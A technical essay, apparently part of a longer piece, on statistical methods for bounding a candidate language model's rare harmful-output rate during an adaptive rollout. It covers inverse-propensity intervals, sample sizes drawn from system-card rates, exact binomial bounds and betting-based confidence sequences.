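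A developer who keeps a fixed floor, such as 2%, meets every condition in the third column, so the choice depends on the last column. If the router doesn't use the request, √πₜ is the simplest option and needs no variance estimate. If the router uses the request and has learned which requests are risky, the method of Bibaut and colleagues fits best, because it doesn't require the predictor to have learned this too.

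Kato's method can also use the standard error from Hadad and colleagues. Kato uses gₜ to set both the weights and the width of the interval, so an error in gₜ can make the interval far too narrow. Calculating the width from the observed squared errors means that only the weights depend on gₜ. In the earlier case where Kato's interval covered the truth only 53% of the time, the router's rule and the predictor stayed fixed, so the weights were all equal and didn't cause the low coverage. Using the observed squared errors there would bring coverage back to about 95% in a long log.

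### Is the observed spread enough without weights?

Saco goes further and leaves the scores unweighted. The interval is the one an analyst would compute by default:

average score ± 1.96 · √(V̂/n)

where V̂ is the ordinary sample variance of the scores. It requires no estimate of σₜ, no copies of the router's old rules and no accurate predictor. In a simulation with 5,000 units and a constant 50% propensity, coverage was between 93.7% and 95.6% whether the predictor was exact, misspecified or absent. Leaving the predictor out only made the interval twice as long.

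Saco's theorem concerns the sum of the errors divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. It states that this ratio approaches a standard bell curve at a sample size fixed in advance, even if the variance never settles. The proof rests on a limit theorem with three conditions:

1. The total conditional variance grows without limit.
2. The sum of squared errors, divided by that total, approaches 1.
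3. No few errors dominate the sum.

None of these requires the total variance to be similar from run to run. *Demistifying Inference after Adaptive Experiments* (2024) notes that almost all martingale central limit theorems do require a condition like this, and *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* (2026) relies on the same variance condition as Kato. The requirement is unavoidable for independent errors. *Necessary and sufficient conditions for the self-normalized central limit theorem* (2026) proves that the ratio can be normal in the limit only if the observed spread approaches a sequence of fixed numbers. That result doesn't settle the question for a router, whose errors are dependent, but an example using a sequence of coin tosses does.

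Let every error in the first half of a log be +1 or −1 with equal probability. If the sum of these errors divided by √(n/2) is above 1.96 or below −1.96, all later errors are +δ or −δ, where δ is a small number. Otherwise they stay at +1 or −1.

All three conditions hold. Each error has mean zero given the past, and none exceeds 1 in size. The total conditional variance is at least n/2, so it grows without limit. Each squared error equals its conditional variance, so the ratio in condition 2 is exactly 1.

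As δ approaches zero, the later errors add almost nothing to the sum or the spread in the 5% of runs where the first half exceeds 1.96. The final ratio in those runs stays above 1.96, so the interval misses. In the remaining runs the errors continue as before, and another 3.3% of all runs end above 1.96. A nominal 95% interval therefore misses about 8.3% of the time, which is the known error rate for testing at the 5% level halfway through an experiment and again at the end. More data doesn't help, because the halfway result is just as likely to exceed 1.96 however long the log is.

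Dividing each error by its own standard deviation fixes this, because it turns the small errors back into +1 or −1. The standardised sum is then a sum of n fair coin tosses, and the miss rate returns to 5%.

### How large is the error for a real router?

A router that raises the candidate's share has a similar effect, because later scores vary less and do less to offset the first half. But it can't eliminate that variation, and it usually raises the share only after good results. For a release decision, the important failure is an upper bound below the true harm rate. One example is a bound set at the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors, which should fail 5% of the time, computed from a log long enough for the bell curve to apply within each phase.

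Suppose the router raises the share from 5% to 50% after a lucky start, meaning a below-average number of harmful outputs in the first half, and otherwise keeps it at 5%. The variance per score falls to a tenth in runs with a lucky start. The bound then fails about 5.1% of the time, a negligible increase from about 5.0% if the router had never reacted. Lucky starts account for 5.0 percentage points of the 5.1, up from 4.9, and unlucky starts account for the other 0.1.

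The bound fails somewhat more often with other routers. In the rollout of 10 million requests, where the share goes from 10% to 50% after a good first half and to 2% after a bad one, it fails about 5.9% of the time. Another router raises the share from 5% to 50% only after a test at the 5% level finds the harm rate below a safety limit. If the candidate's true rate is exactly at that limit, the bound fails about 6.8% of the time. Standardising the terms would bring all three failure rates back to 5% in a long log.

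These errors are small compared with those caused by a badly wrong σₜ, so the plain average with its observed spread is still a useful check on a weighted interval. Similarly, in Hadad and colleagues' two-stage design with identical options, the inverse-propensity average divided by its estimated standard error was visibly not normal, but the departure was fairly small. They concluded that dividing by an estimated standard deviation is not enough and that the weights matter too.

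### Saco's simulations avoided the difficult case

Saco tested a design with a random variance. The first 50 units had an equal chance of either treatment. The propensity for the remaining units was 80% if the estimated effect in the first 50 was zero or positive, and 20% otherwise. One treatment's outcomes had nine times the variance of the other's, so the variance per score was 16.25 under one propensity and 46.25 under the other. Over 1,000 repetitions, Saco compared the observed spread with a fixed variance of 31.25, the average of the two.

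| Units | Coverage, observed spread | Coverage, fixed variance | Average length, observed spread | Average length, fixed variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 95.5% | 94.4% | 1.506 | 1.549 |
| 500 | 95.7% | 93.9% | 1.002 | 1.033 |
| 1,000 | 94.8% | 93.8% | 0.696 | 0.711 |
| 2,000 | 94.6% | 94.7% | 0.476 | 0.496 |
| 5,000 | 95.9% | 94.1% | 0.303 | 0.311 |

With the fixed variance, coverage differed greatly between the two paths, which the overall figures don't show. Up to 2,000 units, it was 89% on the high-variance path and 99% to 100% on the other. With the observed spread, it was 94% to 97% on both. This is good evidence that an interval should use the variance of the path the router took.

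Saco left the first 50 units out of the estimate, so the result is not evidence for the disputed part of the theorem. Those units decided the variance, and the remaining scores were independent draws with a single variance on each path, so the ordinary central limit theorem applies to each path separately. Keeping the 50 units would have made little difference in the larger experiments, where they are 1% of 5,000. The theorem holds when the variance depends only on an early phase whose share of the log shrinks to zero, but it fails when that phase remains a substantial part of the log, as with a router that reacts halfway through.

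Saco's other adaptive designs, in which past-only fitting had near-nominal coverage, kept changing the propensities while scoring units. But those routers responded gradually to many units, so the total variance probably differed little between runs. With 1,000 repetitions, each coverage figure is also uncertain by about 0.7 percentage points, which makes it too imprecise to detect an excess as small as 0.1 percentage points.

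## How much candidate traffic does a rare harm need?

The intervals described so far become accurate only as the log grows. For a rare harm, the number of requests is a poor guide to whether the log is large enough, because precision depends on how many harmful outputs the candidate produced. A log of a million requests is still too small if it contains only three harmful outputs from the candidate.

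### About fifteen harmful outputs

For rare harms, the variance of one request's inverse-propensity score is close to θ/π. With a constant share over n requests, the half-width of a 95% interval is therefore close to

1.96 · √(θ/(πn))

Dividing by θ gives the half-width as a fraction of the rate itself:

1.96 / √(nπθ)

The candidate answers about nπ requests, so its expected number of harmful outputs is about nπθ. For the interval's half-width to be half the harm rate, nπθ must be 3.92², or about 15. At a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, that takes about 154,000 answers from the candidate. If the candidate receives 1% of traffic, the router must handle about 15 million requests. Reducing the half-width to a quarter of the harm rate takes four times as many expected harmful outputs, candidate answers, and total requests.

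When the candidate's share changes, the estimate is less precise than one from a constant-share log with the same expected number of harmful outputs. With weights of √π, it is as precise as one from a constant-share log with θ(Σ√πₜ)²/n expected harmful outputs, which never exceeds the expected number in the actual log. Suppose a developer fixes the candidate's share in advance at 10% for the first 50,000 requests and 2% for the next 50,000. At a harm rate of 0.2%, the candidate should produce 12 harmful outputs. A constant-share log that gave the same precision would have 10.5 expected harmful outputs with weights of √π and 6.7 with equal weights.

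### How rare are unsafe outputs in practice?

Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI had it rewrite the last answer in conversations broadly representative of recent traffic, then labelled the new answers automatically. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimated that about 1 in 2,100 outputs would violate the harassment policy (99.9534% would not). OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 conversation turns for GPT-5.6 Sol, or about 1 in 11,600. It also forecast that, compared with GPT-5.5, disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% and disallowed mental health responses would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%.

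Some harms are rarer still. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tracked 19 kinds of undesirable behaviour in OpenAI models, with rates that spanned four orders of magnitude. They note that a behaviour needs a true rate of roughly 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 samples.

The table applies the fifteen-output rule to these rates.

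| Harm | Rate | Candidate answers needed | Requests needed at a 1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.07% | 22,000 | 2.2 million |
| Harassment, GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.047% | 33,000 | 3.3 million |
| Mental health, GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.02% | 77,000 | 7.7 million |
| Harassment, GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0086% | 179,000 | 18 million |
| A behaviour at Sheahan and Carroll's threshold | 0.003% | 512,000 | 51 million |

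The 0.2% in the running example is therefore generous. OpenAI's forecasts also leave out its other safeguards, such as classifiers that block an answer, so violations that reach users should be rarer than these figures. (The two harassment rates don't show a fivefold improvement, because OpenAI changed its forecasting pipeline between the two releases.)

Comparing two versions takes more data than estimating one rate. A developer needs about 235,000 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the harm rate from 0.05% to 0.07% with a test at the 5% level. OpenAI calculates the expected noise in its forecasts from violation counts, and found the largest errors in the rarest categories.

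Failure rates on deliberately difficult prompts don't show how much traffic a rollout needs. GPT-5.6 Sol gave disallowed answers to 5.2% of the hard prompts about sexual content, 74 times the rate forecast for ordinary traffic. A developer who used that figure to plan a rollout would ask for about 300 answers instead of 22,000. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October 2025, the newer of two GPT-5 versions failed on 29% of hard prompts involving threatening harassment. OpenAI warned in the addendum that such error rates don't represent average traffic, and repeated the warning in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

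### Normal intervals fail on the dangerous side

If the harm rate is 1 in 5,000 and the candidate has answered 5,000 requests, the chance that none of its answers was harmful is (1 − 1/5,000)^5,000, or 37%. When that happens, every inverse-propensity score is zero, so the estimate and the observed spread are both zero and the 95% interval contains only zero. Reweighting the scores can't help, because they are all zero.

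The floor in Kato's variance estimate keeps the interval from collapsing, but this arbitrary number alone then determines the upper limit. If those 5,000 answers came from 50,000 requests and the floor is 0.0001, the interval extends only to 0.009%, which is below the true rate of 0.02%.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) describes the same collapse when a model gets every question right or every question wrong. In its simulations with 100 questions, nominal 95% normal intervals covered the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. The simulations drew that accuracy uniformly from 0 to 1, so most of the tests had plenty of both right and wrong answers. Rates of rare harms are close to 0, where normal intervals do much worse.

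For a constant share π, the inverse-propensity interval is (k ± 1.96√k)/(πn), where k is the number of harmful outputs. Since k is approximately Poisson, we can calculate the chance that the interval falls entirely below the true harm rate and the chance that it falls entirely above it, each of which should be 2.5%.

| Expected harmful outputs | Interval wholly below the true rate | Interval wholly above it |
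|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.8% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 0.5% |
| 15 | 7.0% | 1.1% |
| 50 | 3.4% | 1.7% |

With 15 expected harmful outputs, the upper limit is too low almost three times as often as it should be. One reason is that the distribution of a rare count is skewed to the right, because the count can't fall below zero but can go well above its mean. The skewness is 1 divided by the square root of the expected count, so it shrinks slowly as the expected count grows. The other reason is that the estimate and its standard error rise and fall together. A candidate that happens to produce few harmful outputs gets a low estimate and a narrow interval, which ends below the true rate. One that happens to produce many gets a high estimate and a wide interval, which usually still includes the true rate.

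Unequal propensities increase the skew. The log with planned shares of 10% and then 2% has 12 expected harmful outputs, but its equally weighted estimate is as skewed as one from a constant-share log with about 3. With weights of √π, the equivalent number rises to between 7 and 8.

If the candidate produced 15 harmful outputs in 150,000 answers, the estimated harm rate is 1 in 10,000. The normal approximation gives an interval of 0.49 to 1.51 per 10,000, while the exact interval for a count is 0.56 to 1.65. The fifteen-output rule therefore sets the upper limit slightly too low. It takes about 24 harmful outputs to bring the exact upper limit down to one and a half times the estimate.

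### What a harm predictor can and cannot save

A predictor can't replace harmful outputs when nobody can tell beforehand which requests will lead to them. A perfect predictor brings the variance down to the formula given earlier for σₜ², which Kato quotes as a lower bound under a fixed routing rule. At a constant share, the saving is ((1 − π)/π) · E[p(X)²], where p(X) is the true probability of harm for request X. As a fraction of θ/π, the most that any predictor can save is

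(1 − π) · E[p(X)²]/θ

The ratio E[p(X)²]/θ is the candidate's average risk of failure on the requests that end in a harmful output. That average must be above 50% to halve the traffic that an estimate needs.

The scores on hard prompts suggest that language models seldom fail so predictably. GPT-5.6 Sol gave disallowed answers to 29% of hard prompts about gore, its worst category, and to between 1% and 7% of those in each other category. OpenAI built that set around cases where existing models fell short. If all harmful outputs came from prompts like these, and the prompts within each category were equally risky, a perfect predictor would remove about 5% of the variance for sexual content and 29% for gore. The reduction would be larger if a few prompts nearly always caused a failure, as a working jailbreak might, and the rest were nearly harmless.

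### A router that avoids harm starves the estimate

Routers that learn from harm labels steer the candidate away from the requests that would reveal its harm rate. In the earlier case, one request in ten carries a 2% risk and the rest carry none, so the harm rate is 0.2%. If the router gives the candidate the same share of risky and harmless requests, it takes about 7,700 candidate answers to see 15 harmful outputs. If the router instead gives the candidate 2% of risky requests and 50% of harmless ones, it takes about 174,000 answers, out of 384,000 requests. The candidate then gets 45% of the traffic, but nearly all of it is uninformative because it carries no risk.

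Sending the candidate a larger share of risky requests than of other requests speeds things up. If the candidate gets 10% of risky requests and 1% of the others, 77,000 requests are enough, and the candidate answers only about 1,500 of them. Users still receive about 15 harmful outputs, but they receive them sooner. A harm predictor can therefore greatly reduce the traffic needed, provided that it is used to guide the router before the draw rather than to adjust the scores afterwards.

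A router can also leave too little data for the estimate by letting the candidate's share of traffic shrink towards zero as the rollout continues. The theorems compared earlier range from Kato's, which requires a fixed minimum share, to that of Hadad and colleagues, which lets the share shrink like t^(−α) for any α below 1 if routing doesn't depend on the request. Bibaut and colleagues have a stricter limit on α, 1/3, because of how they estimate σₜ. If the analyst already has a consistent estimate of σₜ, their asymptotic normality result holds for α up to 1/2.

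Whitehouse, Brunskill and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments*, also allow any α below 1, even for routers that use the request. They estimate the gain from the best policy in a class over a baseline policy. They explain that subtracting the baseline stabilizes the variance of their estimates, so the result doesn't carry over directly to the harm rate of a single version.

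These limits apply as the log grows without bound, and they are far too permissive for planning when harms are rare. The next table shows how many requests a candidate with a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 would have to handle to produce 15 harmful outputs.

| Candidate's share at request t | Requests needed |
|---|---|
| Constant 1% | 15 million |
| t^(−1/3) | 33 million |
| t^(−1/2) | 5.9 billion |
| t^(−0.7)/3, the floor in Hadad and colleagues' simulations | More than 10¹⁷ |

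Hadad and colleagues point out that their theorem requires more traffic for inferior options than algorithms with the best possible rate of learning give them. If the candidate's share of traffic at request t is 1/t, it would answer about 21 of the first billion requests. If a router uses the candidate only a finite number of times, however long the rollout lasts, no estimator can converge to its harm rate.

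### What a minimum share costs

The candidate's guaranteed minimum share of traffic affects how long the estimate takes but not how many harmful outputs it needs. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day and the candidate's harm rate is 1 in 10,000. The candidate would produce 15 harmful outputs in about 15 days with a minimum share of 1%, or in about five months with 0.1%. If the older version's harm rate is half the candidate's, users see about 8 more harmful outputs in either case than if the older version had handled those requests. The smaller share spreads them over a longer period, which gives the developer more time to react but leaves the rate uncertain for longer.

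Some analysts avoid the floor by *clipping* the weights afterwards, which means replacing any 1/π above a chosen cap with the cap. *Doubly robust off-policy evaluation with shrinkage* (2019) justifies clipping as a way to minimise a bound on the mean squared error. It accepts some bias in return for less variance. For a request with propensity π and a cap of M below 1/π, the mean score becomes

p + (1 − Mπ)(f − p)

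Clipping thus replaces part of the evidence with the predictor's output. If the predictor returns zero, the estimate leaves out the harm in that part.

In the log with planned shares of 10% and then 2%, capping the weights at 20 gives harmful outputs from the second half only 40% of their proper weight. The inverse-propensity estimate then averages 0.14% when the true rate is 0.2%. Its standard error falls from 0.077 to 0.042 percentage points, and its typical total error, including bias, falls slightly from 0.077 to 0.073. But a nominal 95% interval would contain the true rate only about 71% of the time, even if the estimate were exactly normally distributed, and almost every miss would understate the harm. Capping is reasonable for ranking policies by estimated value but bad for a safety bound. The analyst must also choose the cap, which Zhan and colleagues describe as a challenging tuning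 problem.

### An exact bound when the router ignores the request

If routing doesn't depend on the request, a developer can bound the harm rate without a normal approximation. The developer fixes a number m before the rollout, counts the harmful outputs among the candidate's first m answers, and applies an exact binomial bound to the count. If the candidate never reaches m answers, the developer reports no bound.

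The bound goes back to Clopper and Pearson in 1934. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, use the two-sided version to bound the chance that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. For a one-sided 95% upper bound after s harmful outputs, U(s) is the rate that solves

P(a binomial count with m trials and rate U is s or lower) = 0.05

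If none of the m answers is harmful, the upper limit on the harm rate is U = 1 − 0.05^(1/m), or about 3/m. For 5,000 answers, U is 0.06%, whereas the normal interval gave zero.

The proof that this works on an adaptive log has four steps. It assumes that requests are independent draws from one stream, that the candidate doesn't change, and that the router's choices depend only on past records and its own random numbers.

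1. When the router picks the candidate, the new request is independent of everything behind that choice. The label is therefore 1 with probability θ, whatever the earlier labels were.
2. If the log ends before the candidate has given m answers, fill the remaining places with imaginary labels, each independently 1 with probability θ. The m labels are then independent in every run, and their sum S has a binomial distribution.
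3. U(S) is below θ only when S is so low that a count that low or lower has a probability under 5%. This happens in less than 5% of runs.
4. The developer reports a false bound only if the candidate reaches m answers and U(S) is below θ. Both together can't be more likely than the second alone, so the chance is below 5%.

The argument uses no propensities, no variance estimate and no limit theorem, and it holds for any m and any θ. It does need m to be fixed in advance. The total number of answers at the end of the rollout won't do, because the router chose it partly in response to the labels. (Bounds based on betting, which stay valid at every moment, remove the need to choose m.)

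These are the upper bounds for m = 5,000:

| Harmful outputs in 5,000 answers | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.060% |
| 1 | 0.095% |
| 2 | 0.126% |
| 5 | 0.210% |
| 10 | 0.339% |

Bowyer and colleagues consider Clopper and Pearson's interval too wide and prefer either the Wilson interval, an improved approximation for proportions, or a Bayesian interval. That is sensible for measuring accuracy on a benchmark, where errors in either direction are about equally bad, but riskier for a one-sided safety bound. When there are no harmful outputs, Wilson's one-sided 95% bound is about 2.7/m instead of 3/m. If the true rate is just above 2.7/m, the candidate produces no harmful outputs 6.7% of the time, and the bound is then too low.

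The choice of m depends on what the developer wants to show. About 30,000 answers with no harmful outputs are enough to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, but a candidate with half that rate would pass this test only 22% of the time. With about 194,000 answers and up to 12 harmful outputs allowed, it would pass 82% of the time. If the router sends the candidate 1% of requests, collecting that many answers takes about 19 million requests.

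A large m can also make more than 5% of the reported bounds false. In the running example, a developer who sets m at 20,000 gets a bound only in the 58% of rollouts where the candidate's share rises, which are the ones that began with few harmful outputs. At most 5% of all rollouts produce a false bound, but these could make up as much as 8.6% of the reported bounds. Setting m at 5,800 nearly removes the problem, because the candidate almost always gives that many answers even if its share is cut.

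The method fails if the router's choice depends on the request, because the candidate's answers are then no longer a representative sample. In the case where one request in ten carries all the risk, the candidate received 2% of risky requests and 50% of harmless ones. Only about 0.009% of its answers would be harmful, so the binomial bound would settle near that figure instead of the true rate of 0.2%.

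A developer can restore the guarantee by assigning the minimum share at random, separately from the router. Before requests reach the router, a random draw sends, say, 1% of them straight to the candidate and marks those records in the log. The router can assign the rest by any rule. The bound then applies to the first m marked answers, because the draw, unlike the router, doesn't depend on the request. Harmful outputs elsewhere in the log don't count towards this bound, so all 19 million requests in the last calculation would have to go through the draw.

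## Can the interval be read during the rollout, or after choosing a winner?

A team that puts a new version on live traffic will check its harm rate every day and release it or roll it back depending on the result. The intervals derived so far don't allow this, because their guarantee holds for one version at one sample size, both fixed in advance. A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals that all contain the true rate simultaneously with the stated probability, so a team can check it daily and stop at any time. Picking the version that looked safest needs a separate correction.

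### What daily looks do to a 95% interval

Each time a team reads the interval, there is another chance that it misses the true harm rate. Looking twice raises the chance of at least one miss from 5% to 8.3%. In a log long enough for the bell curve to apply, ten equally spaced looks raise it to 19%, and fifty raise it to 32%. If the team kept looking forever, the interval would be certain to miss at some point.

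The exact binomial bound fails in the same way if the team recalculates it after every answer instead of waiting for the planned m answers. By the time the expected number of harmful outputs reaches ten, the 95% upper bound has dropped below the true rate at least once in about 12% of rollouts. If the team releases the candidate the first time the bound falls below a safety limit, and the true rate is just above that limit, it wrongly releases the candidate in about 12% of rollouts instead of 5%.

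Even a careful analyst can invalidate a confidence interval by checking it early. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an analyst who finds an interval promising but inconclusive, and so collects more data. The final sample size now depends on the first result, so the second interval has lost its coverage guarantee.

One remedy is to schedule the looks in advance. Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, traces this approach to the group-sequential designs of the 1970s, which control the error across all the planned interim analyses. For ten equally spaced looks, one such design uses 2.56 standard errors instead of 1.96, so each interval is about 30% wider. However, the schedule is hard to keep during a rollout because an incident will make the team look between planned analyses.

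### Betting against a harm rate

A confidence sequence can be read at any time, without a schedule set in advance. The simplest way to build one is to imagine a bettor who tries to get rich by betting against a guessed harm rate.

Write φₜ for the inverse-propensity term of request t, which is 1/πₜ if the candidate answered with a harmful output and 0 otherwise. Given the past, its mean is θ. To test a guess v, the bettor starts with a capital of 1 and chooses a stake λₜ before each request, using only past records. After the request, the capital is multiplied by

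1 + λₜ(v − φₜ)

A positive stake is a bet that the true rate is below v. The bettor gains a little on each request without a harmful output and loses a lot on each request with one. If the true rate is exactly v, the multiplier has mean 1 whatever the stake, so the capital is a martingale and doesn't grow on average. The stake must be small enough that the capital never becomes negative.

*Ville's inequality*, published by Jean Ville in 1939, limits the probability that such a bettor's capital ever gets large. If the capital starts at 1, can't grow on average and can't become negative, the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. A bettor who quits on reaching 20 still has an average final capital of at most 1, because quitting early can't turn a fair game into a favourable one. If more than 5% of runs reached 20, those runs alone would push the average above 20 × 5% = 1.

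The confidence sequence comes from playing this game against every possible rate v at once. A rate is rejected as soon as the capital bet against it reaches 20, and the rates not yet rejected form the interval. The true rate θ is rejected only if the capital in the game with v = θ ever reaches 20, which happens in at most 5% of rollouts, however often anyone checks the interval. The argument doesn't rely on a normal approximation or a variance estimate, and it allows the router to change its rule after every label.

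### The bound when nothing harmful has happened

Suppose that routing ignores the request, so πₜ is known before the request arrives. A harmful output multiplies the capital by 1 + λₜ(v − 1/πₜ), which stays at or above zero as long as λₜ is at most πₜ/(1 − πₜv). A bettor who always stakes this maximum loses everything on the first harmful output. Until then, each request multiplies the capital by 1/(1 − πₜv), which is slightly more than e^(πₜv). After a run of requests with no harmful output, the capital is therefore at least

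e^(v · Σπₜ)

It reaches 20 when v · Σπₜ reaches ln 20, which is 3.0. The 95% upper bound is therefore about

3 / Σπₜ

This is the rule of three, with the candidate's expected number of answers, Σπₜ, in place of the actual number. If the candidate answers everything, the betting bound equals the exact binomial bound for zero harmful outputs. After 50,000 requests at a 10% share, the sum is 5,000 and the bound is 0.06%, the same as for a sample of 5,000 answers planned in advance. In this case, being able to check the bound at any time does not make it looser.

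The first harmful output bankrupts this bettor, and the bound stops improving. A more careful bettor stakes half the maximum, so each harmful output only halves the capital, and after k of them the bound is about (6.0 + 1.4k)/Σπₜ. With no harmful outputs, this bound is twice as high as the first bettor's, but it keeps improving after a harmful output occurs.

The developer doesn't have to guess the right level of caution. The starting capital can be divided evenly among bettors who each stake a different fraction c of the maximum, from 0 to 1. Their combined capital is still a fair game, and with rare harms it is close to

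∫₀¹ (1 − c)ᵏ · e^(c · v · Σπₜ) dc

Setting this equal to 20 and solving for v gives the upper bound. The table compares this bound, from the confidence sequence with an expected 5,000 answers, with the exact binomial bound for 5,000 answers.

| Harmful outputs | 95% upper bound at one planned moment | 95% upper bound valid at every moment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.060% | 0.090% |
| 1 | 0.095% | 0.137% |
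| 2 | 0.126% | 0.177% |
| 5 | 0.210% | 0.282% |
| 10 | 0.339% | 0.436% |

Making the bound valid at any time raises it by about 50% when there are no harmful outputs and by 29% when there are ten. In the earlier run with 12 harmful outputs before a cut and 2 after it, the propensities add up to 6,000 and the bound is 0.46%. This bound would be equally valid if the router had acted differently.

As with the binomial bound, the 5% refers to all rollouts, and false bounds can be more common among the rollouts that end in a release.

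### An alarm for rolling back

A team deciding on a rollback needs a lower limit, which it can get by reversing the bet. The multiplier becomes 1 + λₜ(φₜ − v), so the bettor gains from harmful outputs. With λₜ = πₜ, each harmful output roughly doubles the capital, and each remaining request multiplies it by about e^(−πₜv).

Suppose the safety limit is 0.2% and the candidate receives 10% of 50,000 requests. A candidate exactly at the limit is expected to produce 10 harmful outputs. The capital reaches 20 at 19 harmful outputs, while a single planned test at the 5% level would raise the alarm at 16. The capital test needs more because it can raise the alarm on any day. A team that wants the upper and lower limits to hold together with 95% probability should raise the capital threshold from 20 to 40 in both games.

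### When the router looks at the request

The bettor must choose the stake before seeing the request. If the stake depended on the request, some kinds of request would count more than others and the game would no longer be fair at v = θ. When the router's propensities differ between requests, the lowest propensity any request could have had at that moment therefore determines the maximum stake.

This can make the bound much higher, as it should be. In the earlier case, one request in ten carries all the risk, and the router gives the candidate 2% of those requests and 50% of the harmless ones. After 100,000 requests, the candidate has answered about 45,200. If none of its answers was harmful, applying the rule of three to all of them would give a bound of 0.007%, far below the true rate of 0.2%. The betting bound uses 2% for every request and gives 3/2,000, or 0.15%. This is also below the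 true rate, but only 1.8% of such rollouts produce a log with no harmful outputs, which is within the 5% allowed.

### The published methods

*Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas, 2021) introduced this kind of bet to off-policy evaluation. Its main method assumes independent records, a single fixed routing rule and a known maximum weight, so its theorem doesn't cover an adaptive router. The bettor uses half of its capital to bet against values that are too low and the other half to bet against values that are too high. It never risks more than half of its capital on one outcome.

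The bettor also places a second bet, on the weight itself, which is 1/π when the candidate answers and 0 when it doesn't. The average weight is known to be 1, so this bet has no expected gain on its own, but it makes the upper limit usable when the harm is rare. To get an upper limit, the method reverses the labels and looks for a lower limit on the share of safe outputs. Almost every output is safe, so the weighted count of safe outputs mostly reflects how often the candidate answered. With 100,000 requests and 10% of them going to the candidate, the safe count has a standard error of 0.95 percentage points, compared with 0.045 for the weighted count of harmful outputs. A suitable bet on the weight cancels this extra noise.

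To test coverage, Karampatziakis and colleagues generated 1,000 logs of 100,000 records, with weights of up to 100. Coverage of the 95% sequence approached 95% from above, while a simpler version without the second bet was too cautious. In a separate comparison over 500,000 records, the main method took 32 seconds, and its intervals were nearly as narrow as those from a version that took almost three hours, except in the hardest of four settings. The lowest rate in those settings was 5%, which is 25 times the harm rate in the running example, so the tests are a poor guide to the width to expect for rare harms.

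They also tried a release decision using handwritten digits. The new policy was right about 17 percentage points more often than the old one. A 99% confidence sequence built from data the old policy had collected established the improvement after 657 records, while a sequence that ran both policies on live cases needed 440. The off-policy version needed about 50% more data but didn't expose any users to the new policy. This was possible because the old policy already gave every possible answer at least a 1% chance.

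Waudby-Smith and colleagues extended the theory to routers that learn. Their method requires outcomes between 0 and 1, known propensities that are always above zero, and a harm rate that stays the same given the past, though another version allows the rate to drift. Thompson sampling qualifies if the developer can compute its probabilities, but upper-confidence-bound rules don't because their choices are deterministic. The developer may also use a harm predictor fitted on past records when computing the interval.

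They also remove the need to know the largest possible weight. To show why this matters, they describe a treatment that most patients have a one-in-five chance of getting, but a few high-risk patients have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting. Nearly all weights are then 5, but a method that relies on the maximum must allow for 1,000. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) argues for betting on the same grounds, since sequences based only on the range of the data widen in proportion to the largest weight.

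Waudby-Smith and colleagues restrict the predictor's contribution with a tuning value k, and one of the values they suggest is the median of past weights. If the candidate answers fewer than half of the requests, that median is zero, which removes the predictor and brings back all the noise from the weighted safe outputs. For an upper limit on a rare harm, the developer should therefore set k to the known maximum weight, such as 50 for a 2% floor. Even a predictor that always returns "safe" can then remove this noise.

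The choice of formula also affects the interval's width. The paper's simplest closed-form sequence shrinks at the best possible rate in a long log. But for the run with 12 harmful outputs before a cut and 2 after, with k = 50, it puts the 95% upper limit at about 0.95%, twice the 0.46% from betting. (This calculation leaves a logarithmic term unsquared, as the paper's matching formula for quantiles does. The printed formula squares it, which would give more than 2%.) Betting also gave narrower intervals than a closed-form alternative in the paper's own simulations.

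### Reporting the version that looked safest

A confidence sequence accounts for choosing when to stop, but not for choosing which version to report. Suppose five versions each answer 10,000 requests and all have a harm rate of 0.1%, so each should produce about 10 harmful outputs. The version with the fewest will average 6.5, which gives a raw rate of 0.065%, about a third below the true rate.

Choosing a winner also makes the upper bounds less reliable. At this rate, the exact 95% bound is too low 2.9% of the time for a version named in advance (less than 5% because counts are whole numbers) and 13.8% of the time for the version with the fewest harmful outputs.

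The standard correction divides the permitted 5% error rate equally among the versions. With five versions, each gets a 99% bound instead of a 95% one. All five bounds are then correct at once at least 95% of the time, so the winner's bound is correct at least that often, however the winner was chosen. In the example, the winner's bound is too low only 1.4% of the time. A winner with 6 harmful outputs would have an upper bound of 0.146% instead of 0.118%.

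*Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (Molitor, 2026) combines this correction with confidence sequences, so that a team can read the intervals during the rollout and also choose a winner. Each of m versions gets a sequence with error α/m. The team drops a version as soon as its lower limit for harm exceeds another version's upper limit, and stops when one version is left. With probability at least 1 − α, this procedure never drops the safest version.

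Adding versions increases the data needed only slightly. With no harmful outputs, the numerator of the betting bound rises from 3.0 for one version to 4.6 for five and 6.9 for fifty. Small differences between versions matter far more, because halving the gap between the best two roughly quadruples the data needed to separate them. Molitor uses the closed-form sequence, so for rare harms a developer would do better to use betting bounds in the same elimination rule.

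A developer who plans to report several versions can use a weaker standard that limits the expected share of reported intervals that miss the true harm rate. Waudby-Smith and colleagues point out that the e-BY procedure meets this standard for confidence sequences, even though all the intervals come from the same log. It sets each interval's error rate to α times the fraction of versions reported. If the developer reports one version out of five, the error rate is the same 1% as before.

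The same widening occurs when a developer wants a guaranteed harm rate for every category of request. In Hait's comparison, where J categories are equally common and equally variable, adding up J intervals that hold simultaneously gives an overall interval at least √J times as wide as pooling all the records. With nine categories, it is at least three times as wide. If only the overall rate matters for the release, a single pooled interval is the better choice.

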